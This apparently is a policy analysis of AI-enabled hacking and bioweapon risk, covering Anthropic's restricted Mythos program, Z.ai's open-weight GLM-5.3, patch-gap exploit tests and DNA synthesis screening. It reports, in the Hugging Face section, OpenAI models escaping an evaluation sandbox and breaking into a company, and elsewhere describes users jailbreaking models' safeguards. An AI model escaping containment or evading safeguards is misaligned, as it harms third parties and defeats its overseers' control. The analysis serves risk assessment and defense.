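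Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step," which fits the numbers for the early part of the process. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws, about 17% of the total. They confirmed 94% of those as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through this route. It sent another 3,225 findings directly, without independent review. Anthropic says it has left many confirmed flaws unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

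Once a flaw is reported, the delay is in patching it. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, but the number waiting for a fix had nearly tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. This projection is rough because fixes lag behind reports, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

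Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, though that average presumably covers only the flaws they had finished patching. They had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, and some had asked the company to slow down to give them more time. Faster review would therefore mostly lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be patched. Companies fixing their own code did much better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Anthropic's Claude Security tool.

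The dashboard does not track installation. Anthropic warns that a patch counted there may not be widely installed, so this program fully protects users against at most 629 of the known flaws.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities, checked the records about five months into the program in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which may account for some of the difference. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that long waits for review waste some of the effort.

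His comparison of severity ratings matters more for a risk estimate. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, outside reviewers had agreed that 62.4% of the flaws the model rated high or critical belonged in those categories. The samples differ, but together they suggest that the model's ratings overstate how many dangerous flaws it has found.

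### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives a general argument for using this kind of head start. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. Something that once needed a world-class computing center can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep a fixed ability away from criminals forever would have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success.

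Toner proposes treating the delay as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide access, for example by keeping their strongest models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Preparation need not involve AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar systems change their practices, building better defensive tools, and planning for recovery after a large attack.

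Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. The buffer could be too short, particularly if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. The necessary changes, such as overhauling the security of critical infrastructure, could also prove too difficult. She still prefers the strategy to trying to block access indefinitely, but she does not claim that it will prevent catastrophic attacks.

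The buffer for Mythos Preview looks short, and the necessary changes look hard to make in time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's headline estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four months, which would put an open equivalent around August 2026 if hacking ability follows general ability. Withholding Mythos Preview could not delay these rivals. Maintainers were on course to need years to fix the flaws that Anthropic had already reported.

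The running example shows roughly how little the completed patches would reduce marginal risk, which was 200 units a year without any defense. Suppose every attack used one of the 5,087 reported flaws, chosen at random, and 80% of users had installed each available patch. Patches would then stop about 10% of attempts, and the marginal risk would be 180. Real attackers do not choose at random, so the true reduction could be larger if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first. It would be smaller if attackers used flaws that nobody has reported.

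Defenders can also use the buffer for work other than patching. Anthropic advised organizations to require more than a password at login, tighten the default settings on their networks and keep detailed logs, all of which help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. The program's dashboard would not count these improvements, so it understates what defenders may have gained during the wait.

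The buffer also depends on keeping attackers away from the restricted model. People allegedly gained access to Mythos Preview without authorization. If so, the buffer against them ended the day they got in, when most of the flaws the model could find were still unpatched. How long the damage would last depends on what they obtained. Anthropic can cut off someone who uses another person's account, but it could not recover a stolen copy of the weights, just as Meta could not recover LLaMA's weights after they leaked. Unauthorized access would also be hard to include in a risk estimate, because the developer may not know how many people have it or what they have done with it.

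Expanding access to Mythos Preview gives more defenders time to prepare, but each added organization is another place from which access could leak. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

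### What ended the wait

In its May update and again on June 2, Anthropic said it would make a model of this class generally available once it had developed much stronger safeguards for the model against misuse. It did not name a number of patches, a share of users who should have installed them, or any other measure of defenders' progress.

The wait ended that same month. On June 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models and their safety tests. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with protections meant to block dangerous requests. In Anthropic's last published count before then, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws it had reported. The company did not wait for most of the reported flaws to be fixed,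 and most were still unfixed in November.

Safeguards are a reasonable substitute for patches as long as they work. A hosted model that refuses attackers adds little risk even when much of the world's software is unpatched. But if its safeguards fail, the risk again depends on how much software has been patched. According to Stratechery's commentary *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, users apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release. The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released later versions of both models in the autumn.

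OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest category in its safety policy. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while selected defenders can get access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, compared with about two months between Mythos Preview's announcement and Fable 5.

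Anthropic has since made selective access permanent. On October 6 it divided its verification program for security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing members into one of them. Professionals who qualify have fewer requests blocked. Defenders therefore keep an advantage after the public release, as long as the safeguards on the public version hold and no rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

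On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes two of them. Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and it paused the general release of new frontier models without giving an end date. Some news coverage confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic was delaying training by at least six weeks.

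Anthropic made both decisions for internal reasons. It wanted the six weeks to move staff to safety work and to build computing systems that would better protect its weights from theft. It paused general releases because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, did not meet the standard it thought more capable models required. Protecting the weights better could also lengthen the buffer, since a theft would end it. Neither decision depended on whether maintainers had caught up with the flaws that earlier models had found.

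The release pause also did not affect models already on sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. The commentary argues that outsiders cannot verify the original schedule or judge when the work is finished, because Anthropic decides both. It also quotes Amodei's remark that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, so the earlier delay does seem to have set the company back.

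Outsiders can check patches more easily than safeguards. Garrity could compare Anthropic's patch totals with its ledger and find the discrepancies, but he could not have done the same for an unpublished classifier standard. Anthropic has begun to address this by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. These evaluators could in principle judge whether the classifiers are ready, although Amodei has said the company itself will decide in January whether its progress is good enough.

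## GLM-5.3: counting a released model's defensive uses

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it before attackers did. Four months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it called nearly as good as Anthropic's best model at finding software flaws. Z.ai argued that defenders are better off when powerful security tools are open to everyone. To test that argument, an analyst has to estimate how much harm defenders prevent with the model and subtract the harm that attackers add with it.

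### Z.ai's case for openness

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the company wanted about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Subscribers could already use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own service, but Z.ai planned to limit the model's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

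The model's skill at hacking caused the delay. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation that this skill had developed faster than expected. The growth was at least partly intentional, because Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities in controlled practice environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on August 28.

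Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. It announced a program called Open Source Shield to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Its main evidence was a search it had already done with Chinese security teams. Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects after expert review, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. At the time of the announcement, 53 were public, and Z.ai was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects.

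### Subtracting added harm from averted harm

The effect of a release on society can be written as a subtraction:

net effect = harm averted by defenders − harm added by attackers

A positive result means the release reduces harm overall. The second term is the marginal risk, estimated as if no defender used the model. Otherwise the same fixes would count twice, once by reducing what attackers achieve and again as harm averted.

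How much defensive benefit to count depends on whether defenders use the model before attackers do, whether their fixes reach users, and whether they already had an equivalent tool. If a developer measures marginal risk by subtracting what attackers could already do with other tools, it must also subtract from the benefits what defenders could already do with other tools.

Suppose that, as in the running example with no defense, attackers cause 100 units of harm a year with existing tools and 300 with a new open-weight model, so the release adds 200 units. Suppose also that defenders use the model to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used to cause 240 units of harm a year. The release then prevents 40 more units than it adds, but each condition can reduce this benefit.

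| Invented example, first year | Harm averted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| All fixes arrive at once and everyone installs them | 240 | +40 |
| Fixes arrive after six months | 120 | −80 |
| Also, only 75% of users install them | 90 | −110 |
| Also, defenders could have found two-thirds of the flaws with existing tools | 30 | −170 |

Accounting for what defenders could have done without the release is enough on its own to reverse the result. Even if all the fixes arrived at once and everyone installed them, the release would deserve credit for only 80 units if defenders could have found two-thirds of the flaws anyway. The net effect would then be −120. The developer that reported +40 would have subtracted what attackers could already do, but not what defenders could.

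One year is a short period for judging defenses, because a fixed flaw stays fixed. By the second year, all the fixes in the example would be in place, and the harm averted would rise from 30 units to 60. Defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they ran out of serious flaws to fix, as Mozilla expects for a program like Firefox. A developer therefore has to state the period the calculation covers, and should not use benefits from later years to hide a dangerous first year.

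### What the two-week delay gave defenders

Z.ai gave defenders a head start by searching open-source projects for flaws before announcing the model, then giving selected security partners early access. Both steps are useful, but two weeks is little time to repair software. In the invented example, where fixes take six months to arrive, a two-week head start would avert about 9 more units of harm in the first year, before any reduction for users who don't install the fixes or for flaws that other tools would have found.

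Judging by the published figures, most of the flaws Z.ai's search found were still confidential when it released the weights. Under the 90-day convention that Anthropic follows, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on August 14 would have until November 12 before the details became public. Z.ai released the weights 76 days before that deadline. Anyone could then search the same projects with the same model, and might find some of the same flaws before the maintainers fixed them.

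The count of 53 public flaws, about 2% of the total, does not show how many were fixed. Maintainers may have fixed others quietly, and publishing a flaw does not guarantee that users have installed a fix. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved with the delay.

The search also provides little evidence about the value of open weights. Z.ai found the 2,436 flaws while the weights were private and could have reported every one without ever releasing the weights, so the harm those reports averted is not a benefit of the open-weight release.

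### Epoch AI's test of the patch gap

Developers often publish a fix in their source code before they ship the new version to users, so even a defender who finds a flaw first can lose the advantage during this patch gap. Attackers have worked backward from such fixes to the flaws for decades, but this used to take a lot of skill and time.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether GLM-5.3 could do the work instead. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) covers the six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the model received only information that was public on the day that version was released. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

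GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests. A real attacker would have some of these costs too, so $1,000 is the cost of each additional attack after the preparation is done.

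Z.ai had spent part of its two-week delay strengthening the safeguards, but they did not stop the attacks. Ament and colleagues presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Neither Z.ai nor any company hosting the model blocked them.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as published fixes to attack the most recent versions, and it found that flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

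They also tried to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed after spending around $100,000 on computing. They caution that this is not strong evidence of Chrome's safety, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

The experiment still matters for the netting calculation because it shows that a published fix can do harm until users install it, by helping attackers find the flaw. The invented example leaves out this harm by treating an uninstalled fix as worth nothing. An analyst should subtract the extra harm during the patch gap from the harm that the fix later prevents.

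This problem also affects flaws that defenders find with restricted models. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can build exploits from some fixes for flaws that stronger models had found. Patches from a program such as Project Glasswing can therefore help people who have only an open model. The danger is greatest where updates are slow. Epoch was particularly concerned about phones and home routers, which can take weeks or months to get updates.

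### Mozilla's response

Mozilla had started to shorten the patch gap before Epoch published its results. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*) and now ships updates every week. Mozilla keeps bug reports private, but that does not close the gap, because the code is public and GLM-5.3 could work from it.

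On October 29, Mozilla said it had also gone back to keeping regression tests private until a fix ships. These tests check that an old bug has not returned, so they can show an attacker how to trigger it. Mozilla was also checking new code for flaws as developers wrote it, and since February had been using models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for older ones. Over that time it had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

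Mozilla also plans to change the order in which it publishes fixes. An attacker usually needs at least two flaws to take over Firefox, one in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox around it. Mozilla wants to schedule fixes for these layers so that their patch gaps do not overlap. An attacker who learned of one flaw from a recent fix would then have to find the other without that help. Antipov reports that Mozilla has not said when it will start and does not want the new schedule to slow repairs.

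Staggering the fixes should help, but hiding half of the evidence would not always have stopped GLM-5.3, which found an unpublished flaw when it needed one in Epoch's experiment. Mozilla also uses stronger models to remove such flaws before an attacker can find them. Weekly updates are also slower than the attacks in Epoch's test, which all took less than two days. If Mozilla published a fix just after a weekly release, an attacker could have a working attack about five days before the next one. Users who delay installing updates would be exposed for longer.

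### How much harm did the release add?

Epoch's test shows what GLM-5.3 can do, but marginal risk depends on how much worse attackers would have done without it. Ament and colleagues describe results only for GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's tests included more comparisons. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open models are dangerous, so its interpretation deserves caution, but the measurements are useful.

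Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in part of Chrome, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. These results suggest that attackers could use GLM-5.3 to do things they could not do reliably, if at all, with the earlier open model.

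A smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack on Chrome for $20.40 from two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed. Starting from known flaws made this easier than Epoch's task, but the result still supports Epoch's caution about treating the failure against Chrome in its own test as reassuring.

Other evidence suggests the added harm may be smaller than these tests imply. In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron describes giving several models a working attack on PHP, software that runs on most websites, and asking them to adapt it to a different, isolated server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. GLM-5.3 made partial progress but had not broken into the server after more than 20 hours. This is one task run by one company, but it suggests that open models were still behind when an attack required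 many difficult steps.

Hacktron also found no convincing public evidence that criminals had exploited the PHP flaws on a large scale by October 26, even though some systems stay unpatched for months or years. Criminals may be deterred by the risk of prison and the difficulty of turning stolen data into money. But Hacktron looked only days after the flaws became public, so its finding doesn't rule out large attacks later.

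An attacker gains less from an open model if they can already break a closed model's safeguards, at least until the developer fixes them. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What defenders already had

Large defenders had little need for GLM-5.3. Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview for months, and in April it said it had found no kind of flaw that humans could find but the model could not. In November, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown critical flaws in Firefox and proposed fixes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Most of the flaws that organizations like Mozilla find with GLM-5.3 should not count as benefits of its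 release, because these organizations already had stronger tools.

Defenders who lack access to restricted models are the better test of Z.ai's argument. Their baseline was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a lower estimate, placing it level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. By either estimate, anyone could already download a capable tool for finding vulnerabilities.

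Z.ai's scores show which abilities improved most, but nobody had independently verified them when Z.ai announced the model. The scores for Mythos 5 also come from Z.ai.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed, two-hour budget | 29 | 105 | 181 |
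| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed, six-hour budget | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 scored 7.3 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws and more than twice as high at building attacks. The release therefore improved the ability attackers need most much more than the one defenders need most. This comparison is imperfect because defenders also build test attacks, to confirm that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first, and because the flaw-finding score was already near 80% and had less room to rise. Still, an analyst who counts everything defenders can do with GLM-5.3, but only what attackers gained over GLM-5.2, would make the release look much better than it was.

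### Hugging Face and small teams

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders involves GLM-5.2. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated.

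The incident fits the first of the three conditions well. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 when it needed it, and the attackers were OpenAI's own models, which did not depend on Z.ai's release. But the intruders still got in, and the benefit depends on how much better Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 than it would have done with another model. One successful defense also can't show that the release prevented more harm overall than it caused, or what the later GLM-5.3 added.

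A stronger argument for openness is that small teams often cannot get restricted models. Much of the internet depends on software that a few volunteers maintain. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warns that many of these maintainers lack both access to AI tools and the capacity to deal with the flaws they find. His colleague Raffi Krikorian worries that Mythos could widen the gap between large companies and unpaid volunteers.

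Access to a commercial model may not be enough for defenders. KIberblick describes an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyze a flaw in his own software. A provider could not have blocked a model that he ran himself. Someone also scanned his security fix about ten minutes after he proposed it, which shows why the patch gap matters.

GLM-5.3 gives such people access but not more time, and the backlog from Anthropic's open-source search suggests that lack of time limits them more than lack of access. The model would help more if it could write fixes that maintainers trusted enough to use with little checking.

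Few volunteers could run GLM-5.3 themselves. It has about 753 billion parameters, and even its most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and performs markedly worse than the full model. KIberblick considers the full model practical mainly for hosting companies and firms with their own computing clusters. Most small teams would therefore rent access, which Z.ai could have offered to verified users without publishing the weights.

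Open weights protect defenders from losing their tools. When the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, legitimate users lost access too. Nobody can take GLM-5.3 away from a team that has downloaded it, or stop a competing host from offering it. Verified access cannot match this protection, although attackers benefit from it just as much. To estimate the benefit to defenders, Z.ai would need to count the fixes that reached users because a team had the open weights and could not have used a hosted model instead.

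## DNA synthesis screening as a credited defense

Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are public, as GLM-5.3's are, and this would also be true of an open-weight model that was unusually good at biology. But someone who wanted to start an outbreak would still need physical material as well as advice, and companies sell some of that material. Laboratories order DNA online by sending a supplier its sequence, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the order and the customer's identity before shipping.

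Screening is an appealing defense to credit because a supplier can refuse an order even if a model has added to the buyer's knowledge. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that synthesis could "give physical form" to harmful agents designed with AI. Weak screening has been a publicly known problem since 2006, when a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately.

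### How a supplier screens an order

According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, suppliers first compare the sequence in each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents, and flag any match above a set threshold. They compare both the DNA and the protein it would produce, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Specialists call a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin a "sequence of concern".

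The supplier also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards and finds that they agree on two levels of scrutiny. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and when an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also confirm that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

A person then has to decide what to do about a flagged order. A flag does not prove bad intent, because researchers who develop vaccines need some of the same sequences. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, explains that staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. If they are not satisfied, they can refuse it and report it to the authorities. Gammack acknowledges that screening costs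 money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

### Who relies on screening

Government documents have presented screening as a way to make AI safer. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024, the announcement said the framework "helps manage the risks of AI" so that the country could enjoy AI's benefits in synthetic biology. *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide to the framework from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quotes a description of screening as "an effective, targeted measure" against misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. Neither phrase specifies how much of the risk screening removes.

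Bernardi and colleagues argue that removing virology from a model's knowledge might hinder bioterrorists but would also hinder students and scientists. Their general argument is that society can have the useful knowledge without an unacceptable risk if it adapts well enough. Screening is an obvious candidate for such adaptation because it blocks dangerous orders without restricting what anyone can learn.

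AI developers have been slower to count on DNA synthesis screening. None of the four companies behind the open-weight releases of 2024 and 2025 lowered a risk estimate because of it. For hosted models, companies relied on their own protections. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

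In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a law to make screening mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode." The letter shows that these companies want screening to do more as models improve. It is also evidence that the defense is incomplete, since it calls for a requirement that does not yet exist.

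### The credit as a product

A dangerous order has to pass through several steps before screening stops it, so the credit is a product:

credit = share of orders screened × share of dangerous orders detected × share of flagged orders stopped

As an invented example, suppose suppliers screen 80% of orders, their software detects 95% of the dangerous ones it examines, and staff stop 90% of the dangerous orders it flags. The credit is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.68. In the running example, where a release adds 200 units of harm a year without any defense, screening would reduce the marginal risk to about 63 units a year.

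The product is lower than any of the three shares, so a developer that quotes only the software's accuracy overstates the credit. Screening every order would raise the credit most, from 0.68 to 0.86, whereas perfect software would raise it only to 0.72.

The formula covers only attempts that depend on ordering synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Her comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*. If only 60% of attempts in the example required an order, screening would stop 41% of all attempts and the marginal risk would be about 118. An analyst therefore has to specify the threat before applying the credit, as in the first of the six steps Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

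### A buyer who can choose

The 0.68 figure applies to a buyer who picks a supplier at random. A buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen can order from one of them, so for that buyer the credit is zero, however good the other suppliers' software is. Gammack makes the same point from the industry's side, warning that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Suppliers that skip the checks may also win business from those that pay for them.

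A buyer who does not know which suppliers are lax can still try several. If each refuses independently with probability 0.68, the chance that all refuse is 47% after two suppliers and 32% after three. That chance keeps falling with each attempt, so a patient buyer would eventually succeed.

Reporting refusals changes this result, because a single refusal can then end the buyer's whole effort. Suppose each refusal has a 50% chance of leading the police to the buyer. Screening and policing together would then stop about 52% of buyers, however many suppliers they were prepared to try. Without reporting, that share would fall toward zero as buyers tried more suppliers. An estimate should therefore treat refusing and reporting as separate steps, since a supplier that refuses an order without reporting it protects society less than the formula suggests.

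*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes the 2030 screening targets of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which supplier might let an order through, while legitimate customers still get cheap and easy access.

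These targets are close to the invented values above, so a credit of about 0.68 is roughly what one of the field's main funders hopes for in 2030. The coverage target is measured in companies, while the formula uses the share of orders. If a few large suppliers screened most of the world's orders and many small ones screened nothing, the share would be high, but a buyer who shopped around could still find many suppliers that don't screen.

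It may be hard to keep secret which suppliers lack certification, because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need a list of them, and that list helps narrow down the rest. A capable AI model could further weaken the protection that secrecy provides if it helped a novice choose a supplier as carefully as an expert would.

### What the tests found

In 2024, researchers linked to MIT, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, reported that they had ordered DNA fragments of a regulated pandemic virus from 38 suppliers. The suppliers should have stopped the orders, but 36 filled them.

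Only about 5% of the suppliers stopped the order. That figure already combines coverage, detection and refusal, so multiplying it by those shares would count them twice. If the same share applied to every attempt in the running example, screening would reduce the marginal risk from 200 to about 189. The researchers disguised their orders, so the test measures how suppliers handled a buyer trying to evade them. Suppliers would presumably do better against a careless buyer. The test also predates the newest standards and software, so it does not reflect the improvements suppliers have made since.

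Software tests have been more encouraging. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins on a computer, then checked whether the screening software that suppliers use would flag the corresponding DNA. The software could not detect the redesigned versions reliably. After several developers updated their software, it caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their harmful function.

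The 97% figure applies to the proteins that worried the researchers most, and to software with the update installed, so suppliers running older versions do not benefit. The researchers also predicted which proteins would work without making them. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* cautions that scientists have confirmed the function of only some such proteins in the laboratory, so the threat may be smaller than the computer results suggest.

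Wittmann's group returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Several coauthors work for DNA suppliers or for organizations that develop screening software. They know the tools well, but they have a stake in how well the tools appear to work, which is a reason to want independent tests too.

Other researchers expect the problem to grow. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that comparing orders with known threats may no longer be enough, because AI can design proteins that have similar functions but different sequences. It proposes software that predicts whether a sequence could be dangerous, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic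 agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. The credit given to screening therefore needs to be rechecked each year against newer models.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may also make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates, according to Monrad and colleagues. They add that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new techniques can assemble DNA from short pieces. Sentinel Bio is funding work on both problems but admits that screening could become less robust than it had hoped.

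Independent testing could show whether suppliers are keeping up. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that by October 2025 two organizations, IBBIS and SecureDNA, let suppliers take blinded tests of their sequence screening. Suppliers receive a pass or a fail, which is useful to customers, but a risk estimate needs the share of dangerous orders the supplier caught. Testing the whole screening process is harder because it involves conversations between people, and people agree less on what makes a customer legitimate. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research network, was attempting it by placing orders with suppliers. Until such tests produce figures, the share of flagged orders that staff stop remains the least certain part of the formula.

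### Who has to screen in December 2026

A supplier may screen because a law requires it, because its customers would otherwise lose government money, or because it chooses to. These reasons justify different amounts of credit. A law applies even to suppliers that would prefer not to screen. A funding condition affects only suppliers that want publicly funded customers, and voluntary practice leaves out any supplier that would rather not screen.

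| Rule | Whom it covers | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Funding condition | Replaced |
| US national policy of November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Funding condition with penalties | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers in general | Legal duty, if enacted | Before Congress |
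| UK guidance of 2024 | Suppliers and users in the UK | Voluntary | In effect |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU | Legal duty, if adopted | Proposed |
| International standard and industry protocol | Companies that adopt them | Voluntary | In effect |

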